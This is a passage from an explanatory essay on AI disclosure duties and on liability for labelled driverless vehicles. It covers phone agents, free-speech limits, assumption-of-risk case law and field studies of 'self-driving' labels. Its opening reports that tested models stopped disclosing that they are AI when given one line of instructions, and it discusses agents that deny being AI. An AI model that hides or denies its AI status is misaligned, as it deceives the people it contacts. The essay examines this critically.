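These rates may not hold for the models of late 2026, since the tested models date from 2024 and 2025. The tests were also in English and used single questions, not whole conversations. But they show that a company could switch off disclosure with one line of instructions, or weaken it by accident, for example by giving its phone agent a name and a friendly personality to make calls more pleasant.

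Disclosure when asked works for someone who has chosen to talk to an AI character and wants to check what is real, but it works much less well for third parties. The receptionist who took the Duplex call had no reason to ask, and it would be rude to ask every human caller whether they are an AI. Marchegiani thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to keep testing whoever they talk to. Gausen and colleagues accept that their proposal can't directly help people who never think to ask, and present it as a minimum to be combined with other measures.

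An agent that contacts strangers should disclose at the outset that it is an AI and, as a backup, answer truthfully when asked. The backup duty is harder to dispute, because an agent that denies being an AI when sincerely asked has said something false, while it is debatable whether silence is deception.

### Free speech

Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, object to laws that would make every bot identify itself. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and a bot's announcement is a statement by the person behind it, so the government needs a good reason to require one. Lamo and Calo doubt that any one reason could cover every kind of bot. For example, an artist might run an account whose point is that readers can't tell whether a person is writing, and a label would ruin the work.

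They also worry about enforcement. Suppose an anonymous account keeps criticising a local politician, who reports it as an undisclosed bot. If a person is writing the posts, she may have to reveal her identity to prove that she is human. Labels would also make it easy for platforms or foreign governments to block all bots at once.

These are good reasons against a law that covers all automated speech, but they have little force against one that covers Duplex. American courts give governments more freedom to require factual disclosures in commerce, especially to prevent deception, and Lamo and Calo themselves suggest starting with commercial bots. Requiring disclosure when Duplex books a salon appointment would not restrict artistic expression, and Duplex could say that it is an AI without naming the customer. *Everything Is Not Terminator* (Weaver, 2018) favours strong free-speech protection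 for AI but still argues that California needed a bot law, though a better one than legislators had proposed.

In a shorter article, Calo and Lamo write that any regulation should be "justified in reference to the harms bots present". This more directly challenges a right that doesn't depend on harm. If being deceived counts as a harm, the first argument can meet their condition, but the other two may not be enough to justify a law. Those two arguments could still be good reasons for Google to disclose voluntarily, since the First Amendment restricts governments and doesn't settle what companies ought to do. The free-speech objection therefore limits the legal duty mostly to commercial calls and messages, but it doesn't defeat the moral duty.

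### Refusals, disability and messages that a person has checked

A restaurant that hears "I'm an AI" may hang up. Anyone who accepts the third argument won't count this against disclosure, because disclosure is partly meant to let people refuse. Refusal is a more serious problem when the person behind the agent has no other way to call. Someone who can't speak clearly on the phone might rely on an agent to make a doctor's appointment, and a receptionist who rejects all AI callers would prevent her from booking it.

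She might also worry that the announcement will reveal her disability. It could if hardly anyone else used agents, but many people use them to save time, and the agent has to say only that it is an AI, not why she is using one. Letting agents pose as human would get her the appointment by deceiving the receptionist, and it would let every telemarketer deceive people the same way. It would be better to require surgeries and other essential services to accept her agent's call or offer her another way to book that she can use. Her case justifies limits on what the agent must reveal and when others may refuse it, but the agent should still have to disclose that it is an AI.

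The duty to disclose is weakest where a person checks every message. If a customer has an AI draft an email to a restaurant, then reads it, corrects the date and sends it, the restaurant is dealing with him. The same is true if he types each sentence and a synthetic voice reads it out, though a listener might want to know why the voice sounds unusual. Lamo and Calo observe that combinations of human and bot will make disclosure rules especially hard to draft.

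Whether an AI should be disclosed depends on whether a person takes part in the conversation, which includes reading the replies. Suppose a clerk approves 300 outgoing messages an hour and an AI handles all the replies. If a restaurant owner writes back to explain that her chef is ill and that she is sorry about the anniversary dinner, only software will read her message. The clerk's approval does not make the exchange a human one, so the messages should still say that they come from an AI.

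## Assumption of risk in the courts

If a labelled taxi hits a pedestrian and she sues, the company can raise a defence called assumption of risk. If it proves that she knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger, she will recover nothing, or in some places reduced damages. The defence is the legal counterpart of the moral argument for making warned people bear their own losses, and American courts have used it since 1842. Few of the cases involve AI, but judges have had to decide how a warning affects the claims of people hurt by funfair rides, forklifts, learner drivers and a boar. Their reasons are a good guide to how a label on a machine could affect similar claims.

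### Knowledge, understanding and free choice

*Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Stein, 2022) divides the defence into four parts. The injured person must have known the facts that made the situation dangerous, known that it was dangerous, understood the nature and extent of the danger, and voluntarily exposed herself to it. The defendant must prove all four.

Most courts ask whether the injured person actually knew about the danger that hurt her, not whether a sensible person would have known. Stein cites *Rahmig v. Mosley Machinery* (1987), in which a machine known as the Monster injured a man in Nebraska. The name suggested danger, but the man did not know that the machine's hydraulic system was deficient, so the court held that he could not have assumed the risk of that defect. A pedestrian who reads "self-driving" is in much the same position, since she cannot learn from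 the label how the car might fail.

People can understand a machine's dangers without knowing how it works. Most drivers know that a car can injure or kill someone, even though they couldn't explain how its engine works. AI risks are harder to understand, in Stein's view, because even researchers often discover how a system fails only when it does. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, once crashed into a lorry because it did not recognise the white vehicle against a bright sky. If the engineers did not foresee this, a pedestrian could hardly have accepted the risk.

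An act can be deliberate without being voluntary in the legal sense. In a 1978 case about a meat slicer, an Illinois appeal court required a "considered choice", which excludes a moment's inattention. A pedestrian with two seconds to decide whether to step out has little time to make such a choice. Her choice is also not voluntary if the defendant has wrongly left her with no reasonable alternative. This limit matters most to people who never chose to deal with the machine.

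### A waiver, a funfair ride and an ice rink

Assumption of risk is *express* if the injured person agreed to it in words, and *implied* if a court infers it from what she did. Implied assumption is *primary* if the defendant was not negligent, and *secondary* if the defendant was negligent but the injured person knew of the danger and went ahead anyway.

A signed waiver is the usual example of express assumption. In *Tuttle v. Heavenly Valley* (2020), a California appeal court held that a ski resort's waiver barred claims for ordinary negligence, though no waiver could have barred claims for gross negligence. By Stein's count, at least 46 states enforced such waivers in January 2022. Courts often refuse to enforce them when the signer has little bargaining power, as workers usually do, or when the defendant owes a duty to the public, as bus and railway companies do.

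Companies that sell AI products already use such terms. Tesla's 2021 warranty, for example, tried to limit what buyers could claim for the company's negligence. But these terms bind at most the customer who accepts them. A pedestrian does not enter into a contract by walking past a taxi with lettering on its door.

The best-known case of primary assumption is the New York Court of Appeals' *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929). An amusement park at Coney Island had a ride called the Flopper, a moving belt that ran uphill between padded walls and threw many of its riders off their feet. James Murphy stepped on, fell and fractured his kneecap. Chief Judge Cardozo ruled against him, writing that "the timorous may stay at home". Falling was the point of the ride, the name above the gate was "warning to the timid", and Murphy's group had watched other people fall before they joined in.

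The Flopper's name helped to defeat Murphy's claim, and a label on a self-driving taxi might help its company in the same way. But Cardozo said that the case would have been different if the dangers had been obscure, or so serious that riders could assume that somebody had taken precautions against them. Murphy also claimed that he had landed on bare wood. The court said that, if so, the missing padding was a defect that was "not obvious or known", but he had not based his case on it. The ride's name warned riders that they might fall, but not that the padding might be missing. Similarly, a pedestrian who sees the words "self-driving" can reasonably assume that the company has taken precautions against running her over.

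Courts now apply primary assumption mostly to sport and recreation. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a woman sued over an injury in an informal game of touch football, and the California Supreme Court held that players owe each other only a limited duty. The court later explained, in a case about golf, that a player breaches this duty only by injuring someone intentionally or by acting so recklessly that the conduct is "totally outside the range of the ordinary activity". A stricter duty would discourage people from playing hard. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), the court extended the doctrine to bumper cars in a suit by a rider who had fractured her wrist.

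Even where the doctrine applies, it covers only the ordinary dangers of the activity. In a 2018 case about a fight during an ice hockey match, the New York courts repeated that players do not assume "concealed or unreasonably increased risks". Walking to work is also not much like playing hockey. In *Nalwa*, the California Supreme Court observed that recreation is "voluntary in a manner employment and daily transportation are not".

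The leading case on secondary assumption is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Meistrich v. Casino Arena Attractions, Inc.* (1959). Sidney Meistrich fell at an ice rink. There was evidence that the staff had departed from their usual method and made the ice too hard, and therefore too slippery for an average skater. Meistrich had noticed that his skates slipped on turns, but he stayed on the ice and skated cross-handed with a partner.

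The rink could make two arguments, both called assumption of risk. It could argue that skaters accept the ordinary dangers of a well-run rink, which only denies that the rink was negligent. Or it could argue that Meistrich accepted the extra danger of badly prepared ice. The court held that this second argument was a form of contributory negligence, the defence that the injured person was careless too. The test was whether a reasonably prudent person who knew of the danger would have carried on as he did. A man who runs into a building he knows is on fire may lose his claim if he went in to fetch his hat, but may keep it if he went in to rescue a child.

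A pedestrian's knowledge that a taxi is labelled as driverless should not be enough to defeat her claim. A court that follows *Meistrich* will ask whether she was careless to cross, and people who know about driverless taxis cross the road sensibly every day.

### How much of the defence is left

When New Jersey's court decided *Meistrich*, carelessness by the injured person usually defeated the whole claim. Nearly every American state has since adopted comparative fault, which reduces compensation by the injured person's share of the blame. This made secondary assumption of risk look harsh, because it gave nothing to someone who noticed a danger and sensibly took a small risk, while someone who carelessly overlooked the danger could recover part of her loss.

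Most states therefore treat secondary assumption as a form of fault for the jury to weigh. Texas did so in *Farley v. MM Cattle Company* (1975), where even a judge who dissented on another point called the change "an improvement". The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* summarise the law and influence judges, has also rejected a general defence of assumption of risk where there is no contract.

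Stein nevertheless describes the defence as "alive and well". By her count, only two states, Massachusetts and Connecticut, have abolished it completely by statute, and eleven jurisdictions keep it in all its forms. The number of surviving states is a little misleading because it includes states where only fragments remain. The New Jersey Courts' *Assumption of Risk* (2001), a note to judges that the courts revised in 2023, explains that the defence is no longer valid in an ordinary negligence case unless a statute provides for it, so a skier in New Jersey may still face it but an ordinary pedestrian should not.

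Primary assumption of risk, the form that survives best, can have strange results. The Daily Journal's *Implied assumption of risk in sports activities* points out that in California a sensible plaintiff may recover nothing, while a foolish one may recover a reduced amount. The court in *Knight* accepted this because primary assumption depends on whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to prevent the injury, not on how sensibly she behaved. This makes it a poor defence for a taxi company, which plainly has a duty to take care not to hit pedestrians.

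Juries that weigh a warning as part of fault may still give it little weight. Stein describes an electrician who put his ladder too close to a robot running in test mode. Workers at the plant told him to move it, a much more specific warning than any label could give, but he declined. The robot hit the ladder and he fell. A Connecticut jury awarded him more than $3.5 million and put only 2% of the fault on him, apparently because the supervisor on duty knew little about robots. This is only one verdict, and another jury might have been less generous, but he would have received nothing if assumption of risk had fully barred his claim.

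### The boar and the footbridge

Warnings matter less when the person warned has nowhere else to go. In the Texas Supreme Court case *Marshall v. Ranne* (1974), John Ranne's boar had escaped and roamed his neighbour Paul Marshall's farm for weeks. It had charged Marshall ten to twelve times, attacked his wife four or five times and sometimes trapped him in his outhouse. One day Marshall looked around for the boar, didn't see it and set off from his house to his truck. The boar charged from behind and badly injured his hand.

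Marshall knew the boar was dangerous. He had left a note on Ranne's gate that day, warning that it "stalks us just like a cat stalks a mouse". The jury found that he had voluntarily exposed himself to the danger, and the lower courts ruled for Ranne. The Texas Supreme Court reversed them. It reasoned that Marshall could either stay a prisoner in his own house or risk the walk to his truck, which was "only a choice of evils" that Ranne had wrongly forced on him.

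Ranne replied that Marshall, an expert marksman with two guns, could have shot the boar, and the jury had found Marshall negligent for not doing so. But the court held that the victim's ordinary carelessness was no defence to a claim about a vicious animal, because the owner is liable even if he was careful. Shooting the boar was not a reasonable alternative either, since Marshall might have committed a crime by killing a neighbour's hog.

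The court relied on the second *Restatement of Torts*, under which a person does not voluntarily accept a risk if the defendant's wrongful conduct has left them no other reasonable way to avoid harm, or to exercise a right that the defendant may not take away. Marshall had a right to walk across his own land. A pedestrian has a similar right to use the street, and a taxi company cannot make her give it up by painting a warning on its cars.

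This comparison has two limits. The rule applies only if the defendant has done something wrong, so it would not help a pedestrian who steps in front of a carefully designed and run taxi. The alternative must also be a real burden. The Texas court distinguished an earlier case, *Rabb v. Coleman*, in which a landowner could have escaped a known danger by moving a short distance. A pedestrian who could avoid a particular taxi by waiting three seconds at the kerb is more like Coleman, while one who could avoid the danger only by staying off every street where driverless taxis run is more like Marshall.

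In 1951 the House of Lords decided that, under English law, an occupier of premises was not liable to a visitor who fully understood the danger there, even if the visitor had little choice about facing it. Parliament changed this in the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957. A warning alone now frees the occupier from liability only if it was "enough to enable the visitor to be reasonably safe".

Lord Denning explained in *Roles v. Nathan* (1963) when a warning protects an occupier from liability. If the only way to reach a house is over a rotten footbridge, a notice that the bridge is dangerous does not protect the occupier, because visitors still have to cross it. But if there is a safe bridge a hundred yards away, a notice directing visitors to it may be enough.

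In the case, two chimney sweeps died from carbon monoxide while working on a boiler flue. A heating expert had warned them about the fumes more than once, but they went back and worked with the boiler alight. Their widows sued the occupier and lost. Most of the judges thought the warnings were enough for the men to stay safe, and that sweeps should know about the dangers of flues anyway.

The Act covers premises, not roads, but the footbridge example helps distinguish between disclosures. The words "self-driving" on every taxi are like a notice on the only bridge, while a light showing that a particular taxi is not going to stop is more like directions to the safe bridge. The sweeps' case shows that a warning can still defeat a claim if it is specific, reaches the right people and is easy for them to act on.

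### Learner drivers

Learner drivers in Britain have to display a red L on their cars, which is about the closest thing in older law to a status disclosure on a vehicle. People who see it know that the driver may make unusual mistakes. If a label could lower the standard of care, we would expect this one to.

In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), Mr Nettleship had agreed to teach a friend, Mrs Weston, to drive. On her third lesson she failed to straighten the wheel after a turn and hit a lamp post, and he broke his kneecap. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although she was doing her best and he knew far more about her inexperience than an L-plate could have told him. He had not agreed to give up any claim for her negligence. Before the lessons began, he had checked that her insurance covered him, which suggests that he meant to keep his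 right to claim.

The judges also worried that the standard would become unworkable if it varied with what each passenger knew about each driver. The High Court of Australia adopted such a rule in 1986 and abandoned it in *Imbree v. McNeilly* (2008). Imbree let an unlicensed sixteen-year-old drive his car on an outback road. The boy swerved around debris and overturned the car, and Imbree suffered severe spinal injuries. The court held that the boy had to drive as carefully as any reasonable driver, whatever Imbree knew about his inexperience.

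American courts were once much harder on injured passengers. In a 1926 Wisconsin case that Stein cites, a woman recovered nothing for her injuries because she knew the driver had little experience. Cars were still fairly new, and judges treated a ride as a kind of hospitality that guests accepted with its faults. Wisconsin's court gave up this approach in 1962, largely because most drivers had insurance by then. Courts could make a similar change for AI, but injured people would have to wait for it.

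The injured men in *Nettleship* and *Imbree* knew their drivers were inexperienced, and that knowledge mattered. The English court cut Nettleship's damages by half, and the Australian court left Imbree with a 30% reduction. But both men were supervising the driver and could have intervened, while a pedestrian who reads a label on a taxi has no control over how it is driven. If known inexperience does not lower the standard of care owed to a passenger who chose to get in, it is hard to see why a label should lower the standard owed to someone outside the car.

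### Bystanders and badly designed machines

Courts have rarely applied the defence to bystanders, and Stein calls public places the "weakest case" for it. In 1879 the Vermont Supreme Court held that bystanders who had not meant to watch a fireworks display did not assume the risk of injury from it. In *Barr v. Rivinius* (1978), where a machine pushed by a road grader had injured a bystander, an Illinois court found it "difficult to visualize a fact pattern" in which the defence would apply to bystanders.

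However, Stein found two exceptions. A California court held in 1976 that the defence can apply to a person who was neither the buyer nor the user of a car. The other, *Kochin v. Eaton* (1992), is more worrying for pedestrians because the court based its decision partly on the machine's signals. A worker in Indiana sued after a colleague reversed a forklift into her. The court allowed the defence, and noted that the forklift's mirrors, flashing light and beeper were there to warn bystanders, not the driver.

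A company with a light on its taxi would cite *Kochin*. But the accident happened at work, where people have more chance to learn how forklifts move than they have to learn how unfamiliar cars move on a street. A reversing beeper is also more informative than a label, because it tells people nearby that the forklift is moving backwards now, and they can usually step aside. The case therefore supports using an intention signal against someone who noticed it and had time to move, but gives little support to using the words "self-driving" in the same way.

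The California Supreme Court's *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969) gives a reason to treat bystanders better than buyers. Sparks flew from under Sandra Elmore's new Rambler station wagon, and it swerved across the road and hit a car driven by Anna Waters. There was evidence that a defect had caused the drive shaft to come loose. Both women sued the maker and the dealer, but the trial judge stopped the case before it reached the jury.

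The California Supreme Court reversed this and held that Waters could rely on strict liability, under which the seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if nobody was negligent. Buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker and dealer. Bystanders usually can't do either, so the court reasoned that they need, if anything, more protection than buyers. An appeals court later adopted the same argument in *Caruth v. Mariani*.

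The reasoning in *Elmore* counts against using a label to shift losses to bystanders, although the case did not involve a warning and does not abolish assumption of risk in product cases. Someone who buys a driverless car can read about its failures, compare it with others and decide that it is worth the price and the risk. A pedestrian is exposed to the risk without choosing it, and a label does not give her any of the buyer's options.

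A label also does not excuse a bad design. American law treats an unsafe design and an inadequate warning as separate defects. *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) explains that a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A warning is defective if better instructions would have reduced those risks. The third *Restatement* adds that if a manufacturer can reasonably design a danger out, it must do so rather than give a warning that leaves a significant danger in place.

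The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule to a label in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A tyre carried a conspicuous warning not to mount it on a slightly larger wheel, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, mounted it on a larger wheel, and it exploded while he was leaning over to inflate it. The court upheld his compensation because the manufacturer could have used a safer design that its competitors already used. People get distracted and forget warnings, but a stronger tyre still protects them.

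A jury could still consider the warning when deciding whether the design was reasonable. But if a label did not protect the manufacturer from a claim by a mechanic who ignored every part of it, a vague label should not protect a taxi company from a claim by a pedestrian. If a taxi often fails to detect people in dark clothing, and a better sensor would fix this at modest cost, the company has to fit the sensor rather than rely on a sticker that advises pedestrians to wear bright colours.

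Warnings also have to reach somebody who can act on them. Stein quotes a *Restatement* comment on warnings issued after a sale, which requires that the recipients be "in a position to reduce or prevent product-caused harm". The passenger may be able to press a stop button, and the company can recall the fleet, but the pedestrian can only try to get out of the way.

### Could AI revive the defence?

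Stein thinks most scholars have dismissed assumption of risk too quickly. Early users of new AI products are often eager to try them, so it is easy to show that they acted voluntarily. But they usually know little about how the products might hurt them. Courts that read the defence broadly could leave many injured users without compensation, but if courts require users to have known the risks in detail, hardly any company will be able to use the defence.

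She proposes a compromise based on informed consent in medicine, where doctors must explain the risks of a treatment before a patient agrees to it. Companies that want to use the defence would have to disclose more than they do now. In return, courts would sometimes ask what a reasonable person would have known, instead of what the injured person actually knew. Courts would still ask what someone with special knowledge actually knew, but an ordinary user could not defeat the defence by remaining ignorant of risks that everybody else understood.

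This arrangement makes sense for users. A company would benefit from explaining how its product fails, and a user who enjoys the product would have a reason to pay attention. Marchant and Lindor similarly thought that the maker of an autonomous vehicle would have to disclose the likely ways it could fail and roughly how probable they are, which is far more than a one-word sign on a door would tell anyone.

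The bargain works less well for people who never chose the product. They don't get its benefits, and nobody gives them a manual or asks for their consent. An objective test could even make them worse off over time. As driverless taxis become familiar, a court might decide that any reasonable pedestrian knows the taxis sometimes make mistakes. The company could then more easily prove that an injured pedestrian knew the risk, without having told her anything useful, and her main protection would be the requirement that she freely chose to take it.

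Stein recognises that this requirement is hard to meet in public places. She discusses the Uber test vehicle that struck a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a case the company settled with the victim's family. She concludes that Uber could not have relied on the defence because the victim had neither known of the risks nor accepted them. Marchant and Lindor reached a similar view before driverless taxis were in commercial use. They thought the defence might apply to the owner of an autonomous vehicle and possibly its passengers, but not to people in another car. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury held Tesla partly liable in August 2025 for a crash in which one of its cars hit two people beside a parked car. The main dispute was over how to divide the blame between Tesla and the driver.

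So a revival of the defence should mostly concern customers. But a company could try to present third parties as customers of a sort, for example by arguing that people who choose to live in a city with driverless taxis have accepted the risks. In *Snider v. Heartland Beef* (2020), a worker complained that her Illinois employer had collected her finger scans without the notice and consent that state law requires. The employer made a similar argument, that the privacy risks were inherent in the job she had chosen. The court rejected it, partly because nobody yet fully knows the consequences of biometric technology.

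### What the cases mean for addressees, bystanders and absent parties

Addressees are the third parties most exposed to the assumption-of-risk defence, because an agent can warn them of a specific danger before they act. If a restaurant ignores a warning about misheard times, a court could fairly reduce the damages it recovers. Saying "I am an AI" would support the defence much less, because it does not identify the danger, and an employee who has to answer the phone has not chosen the call the way Murphy chose to ride the Flopper.

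The restaurant's negligence claim might fail before a court considers this argument. Most of these cases involve physical injuries, while an agent that books five tables and cancels four costs the restaurant only money. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the restaurant might need to base its claim on a contract or a false statement instead. Stein notes that assumption of risk can also apply to claims about false statements. A restaurant that knew a booking was doubtful and accepted it anyway would therefore have a weak case, whether the caller was a person or a machine.

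A status label should almost never defeat a bystander's claim. A signal that a taxi is not stopping is different, but even if a pedestrian ignored one, most American courts would reduce her compensation rather than refuse it. A status label could still harm her case if the jury thinks anyone who saw it should have been more careful. She would be better off arguing about whether she crossed carelessly than about whether she knew the car had no driver.

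Assumption of risk should not apply to absent parties. If an AI-written tip to the police falsely names a man, he has done nothing that a court could treat as accepting the risk, and the police cannot accept it for him by reading a label that says an AI wrote the tip. His difficulties would come earlier, in finding out who sent the tip and then persuading a court that the sender owed him a duty of care.

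## Labels that say a vehicle is driving itself

Researchers have tested whether labelling a car as self-driving changes how people behave around it. Many people stare at a labelled car, but the label has much less effect on how they drive or walk. In one experiment, drivers were willing to take more risks in front of a labelled car. A jury may still think that anyone who saw "self-driving" on a taxi should have been more careful around it, which assumes that such labels make people more careful.

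In most of these studies, a person is secretly driving the car. Researchers call this the Wizard-of-Oz method, after the fictional wizard who turns out to be a man behind a curtain. It lets them study reactions to driverless cars without putting an unproven one on the road, and change the label while keeping the driving the same. The results are useful only if people believe the car is driving itself, and even then a hidden human may not drive quite as a computer would.

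### A labelled car on the highway

*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. NHTSA published the report in June 2026, but the driving took place in Maryland in 2019. The researchers took a Cadillac on 48 trips around a loop of highways. On 16 trips it looked like an ordinary car. On the other 32 it had the words "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" on its sides and rear, and a pod of equipment on its roof. An illuminated sign on the back of the pod read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

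The same researcher drove on every trip, wearing sunglasses and avoiding eye contact. On half the trips the driver used the car's Super Cruise system, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. The driver kept to the speed limit on those trips, with hands out of sight. On the other half the driver steered by hand, let the speed vary and went up to 5 mph over the limit. A second researcher, sitting behind tinted glass in the back, watched 3,758 drivers pass on the left. Cameras and sensors recorded passing times and the distances to other cars.

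| What other drivers did | No label | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken to pass | About 4.5 seconds | 5.5 to 6 seconds |
| Looked at the car for more than two seconds | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| Looked surprised | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Cut in closely, among those entering the lane ahead | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Tailgated, among those following | 11.1% | 12.2% |

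The long glances are the most worrying change. Jenness and colleagues cite earlier research that links looking away from the road ahead for more than two seconds with a higher risk of crashing. At 60 mph, a car travels about 176 feet in two seconds. People in 28 passing cars, some of them drivers, also seemed to photograph or film the labelled car.

Moving a lane further away is probably safer, because it leaves more room if the labelled car behaves unexpectedly. But changing lanes also carries a small risk, and more than 95% of passing drivers stayed in their lane even when the car was labelled.

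Slower passing is harder to judge, because a cautious driver who slows down has more time to react, but one who slows down to read the lettering spends an extra second distracted beside another car. Almost a third of the drivers stared, so curiosity probably explains much of the delay. The drivers who looked surprised, and the 20 who waved or gestured, were merely curious.

The differences in tailgating and close cut-ins were small enough to be due to chance. Tailgating meant following less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds, and a close cut-in meant entering the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead. The researchers recorded only 168 close cut-ins, so they could have missed an increase of several percentage points.

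Drivers behind the car tailgated less often when its illuminated sign read "Automation ON" (72 of 705, or 10.2%) than when it read "Automation OFF" (105 of 743, or 14.1%), a statistically significant difference. Passing drivers also looked surprised more often when the sign read "ON". Jenness and colleagues take this as evidence that people were reacting to the sign's meaning as well as to the car's strange appearance, which was almost the same in both conditions.

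Drivers tailgated the unlabelled car 11.1% of the time, close to the figure for the "ON" sign, so the difference between the two signs doesn't show that announcing automation prevents tailgating. The "OFF" sign may have attracted tailgaters, perhaps because people moved closer to work out why a self-driving car had its automation off. The difference may also be due to chance. If the wording had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about once in 45 comparisons, and the researchers made dozens.

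### How far to trust the Maryland results

No company was testing self-driving cars in the Washington area in 2019, so hardly anyone on these roads would have seen one before. The car had large lettering and a pod on its roof, and drivers might have stared just as much at any other unusual-looking car. People who see driverless taxis every day presumably stare less, so the label's main drawback may be temporary.

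The researchers couldn't put the lettering on and take it off between trips, so they made half of the unlabelled trips, then all of the labelled ones, then the remaining unlabelled ones. Traffic could have been different during the labelled trips, though they balanced the trips by time of day and day of the week.

The observer in the back seat also knew whether the car had a label, and judged on the spot whether a glance lasted two seconds or a face looked surprised. The researchers had planned for people who didn't know whether the car was labeled to judge this from video, but the cameras couldn't show the passing drivers clearly enough. An observer who expects stares may count more of them, though this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The passing times are less open to this bias because the researchers took them from video.

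All the driving was on highways, where nobody crosses on foot and drivers rarely have to negotiate who goes first. Elsewhere, a driver pulling out of a side road has to guess whether an approaching car will slow down, and a label could affect that guess.

### Pulling out in front of a "self-driving" car

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested 18 drivers on a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands. Each driver waited at the roadside in their own car while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered their hand when they would no longer have pulled out in front of it. On some runs the Prius had a "Self-driving" sticker and a fake laser sensor on its roof. The same professional driver was at the wheel on every run and tried to drive the same way each time.

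The drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps when pulling out in front of the supposedly automated car. They followed it no more closely on average, and left it as much room at the side when they overtook. Soni and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on who controls the distance. A following driver can brake himself, but one who pulls out relies on the car behind to brake. These drivers seem to have expected an automated car to do so more reliably.

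Before the last three "self-driving" runs, the researchers gave nine of the men a note saying that the car drove very safely and could predict what other road users would do. After they read it, the average gap they accepted fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6 seconds, a difference of about 14 metres at 40 km/h. They also pulled back in more sharply after overtaking, leaving 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 seconds on runs without any note.

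Another eight men read a warning that the car couldn't always detect its surroundings and that this sometimes led to unsafe situations. Their behaviour did not change significantly. Some participants said they felt safe because a person in the car could take over. Eight people are too few to show that warnings never work, but a disclosure like this could shift blame without preventing harm. If one of these men had pulled out too late and been hit, a company could have pointed to the warning in its defence.

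The gap result is the best evidence that a label can make driving riskier, but it is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. The participants were all men, most worked in science or technology, and the researchers had shown them how to recognise the automated car. Nobody pulled out in front of it, and lowering a hand a second late carried no risk, so the men may have been bolder than they would be on a real road.

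Other experiments that Soni and colleagues review had mixed results. In a German driving simulator, people in a hurry were more willing to pull out in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. In another simulator study, marking the automated cars made no difference. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers, those who believed in the technology followed an automated car more closely than an ordinary one, while sceptics stayed further back.

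The Chinese result may explain why Soni and colleagues found no average change in following distance. About half of their drivers kept further back from the "self-driving" car and half came closer. The sticker may make some drivers more cautious and others bolder, and a safety agency that looked only at the average would miss both effects. Even if most people are more careful around labelled taxis, those who become bolder may be the ones who get hurt.

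### Pedestrians and the empty driver's seat

Pedestrians often look for a driver, so researchers studying how they react to driverless cars have to hide the driver. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues built a costume from wire mesh, papier-mâché and an ordinary seat cover. The driver could see out through black fabric and steer from the bottom of the wheel, but from outside the seat looked empty. They put "Stanford Autonomous Car" on the doors and bonnet of a Volkswagen and drove it around the Stanford campus in 2015.

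The researchers filmed 67 people who met the car, 49 where a car park exit crosses a pavement and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 they interviewed, 26 thought the car was driving itself. Yet nearly everyone filmed crossed in the usual way. Only two people clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on a day when the hidden driver was deliberately making it stop and then start again. Several others slowed down or hesitated when the car did this.

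People also forgave the car for driving badly. One pedestrian said that they would have had "a really negative reaction" to a human driver who crept forward like that, but minded less because they found the idea of an autonomous car interesting. Such forgiveness helps the company's reputation, but pedestrians might be safer if they were less patient with a car that moves when it shouldn't.

Rothenbücher and colleagues mainly wanted to show that the costume worked. They didn't compare the labelled car with an unlabelled one, so we can't tell how much the lettering mattered. They also ran the study on a Stanford campus, which is full of people who like new technology. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, by Li, Currano and colleagues, later used the method with 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands and confirmed that it works in Europe too. People on their own looked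 at a normal car for longer than groups did, but groups looked longer at the apparently driverless car, perhaps because friends point out a strange car to each other.

*Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, 2017) tested the lettering more directly. On a closed road, a fake driver sat at the wheel, sometimes reading a newspaper, while the passenger secretly drove with a joystick. The car sometimes had signs on its roof, or on its bonnet and sides, saying it was driving itself. Most participants noticed these differences and said the differences influenced them. But neither the gaps in which they were willing to cross nor the stress they reported changed significantly.

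eDriving, a driver-safety firm, summarized the published version of the experiment. It reports that before deciding whether to cross, 83% of participants noticed that the driver was doing something else, and 70% of these said the signs had influenced their decision. People often misjudge what influences them, and a sign may have made them think harder before reaching the same decision. Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out, as they may have among the Dutch drivers.

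A Chinese survey shows why it is risky to rely on what people say they would do. China submitted the results in November 2026 to a United Nations group working on lamps for automated vehicles. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows international vehicle rules, 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away from a self-driving vehicle. In Maryland, only 4.8% of passing drivers did. The countries, years and questions differ, but a regulator who took the survey literally would expect a label to make most drivers change lanes.

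How the car moves matters more to pedestrians than a label saying it drives itself. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, filmed 520 pedestrians around a car with a hidden driver, mainly to compare displays that showed what it was about to do. Many of those they surveyed said they still relied on ordinary cues from the vehicle when deciding whether to cross. A "self-driving" label adds nothing to those cues, because it looks the same whether or not the car is about to stop.

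### Will people bully labelled cars?

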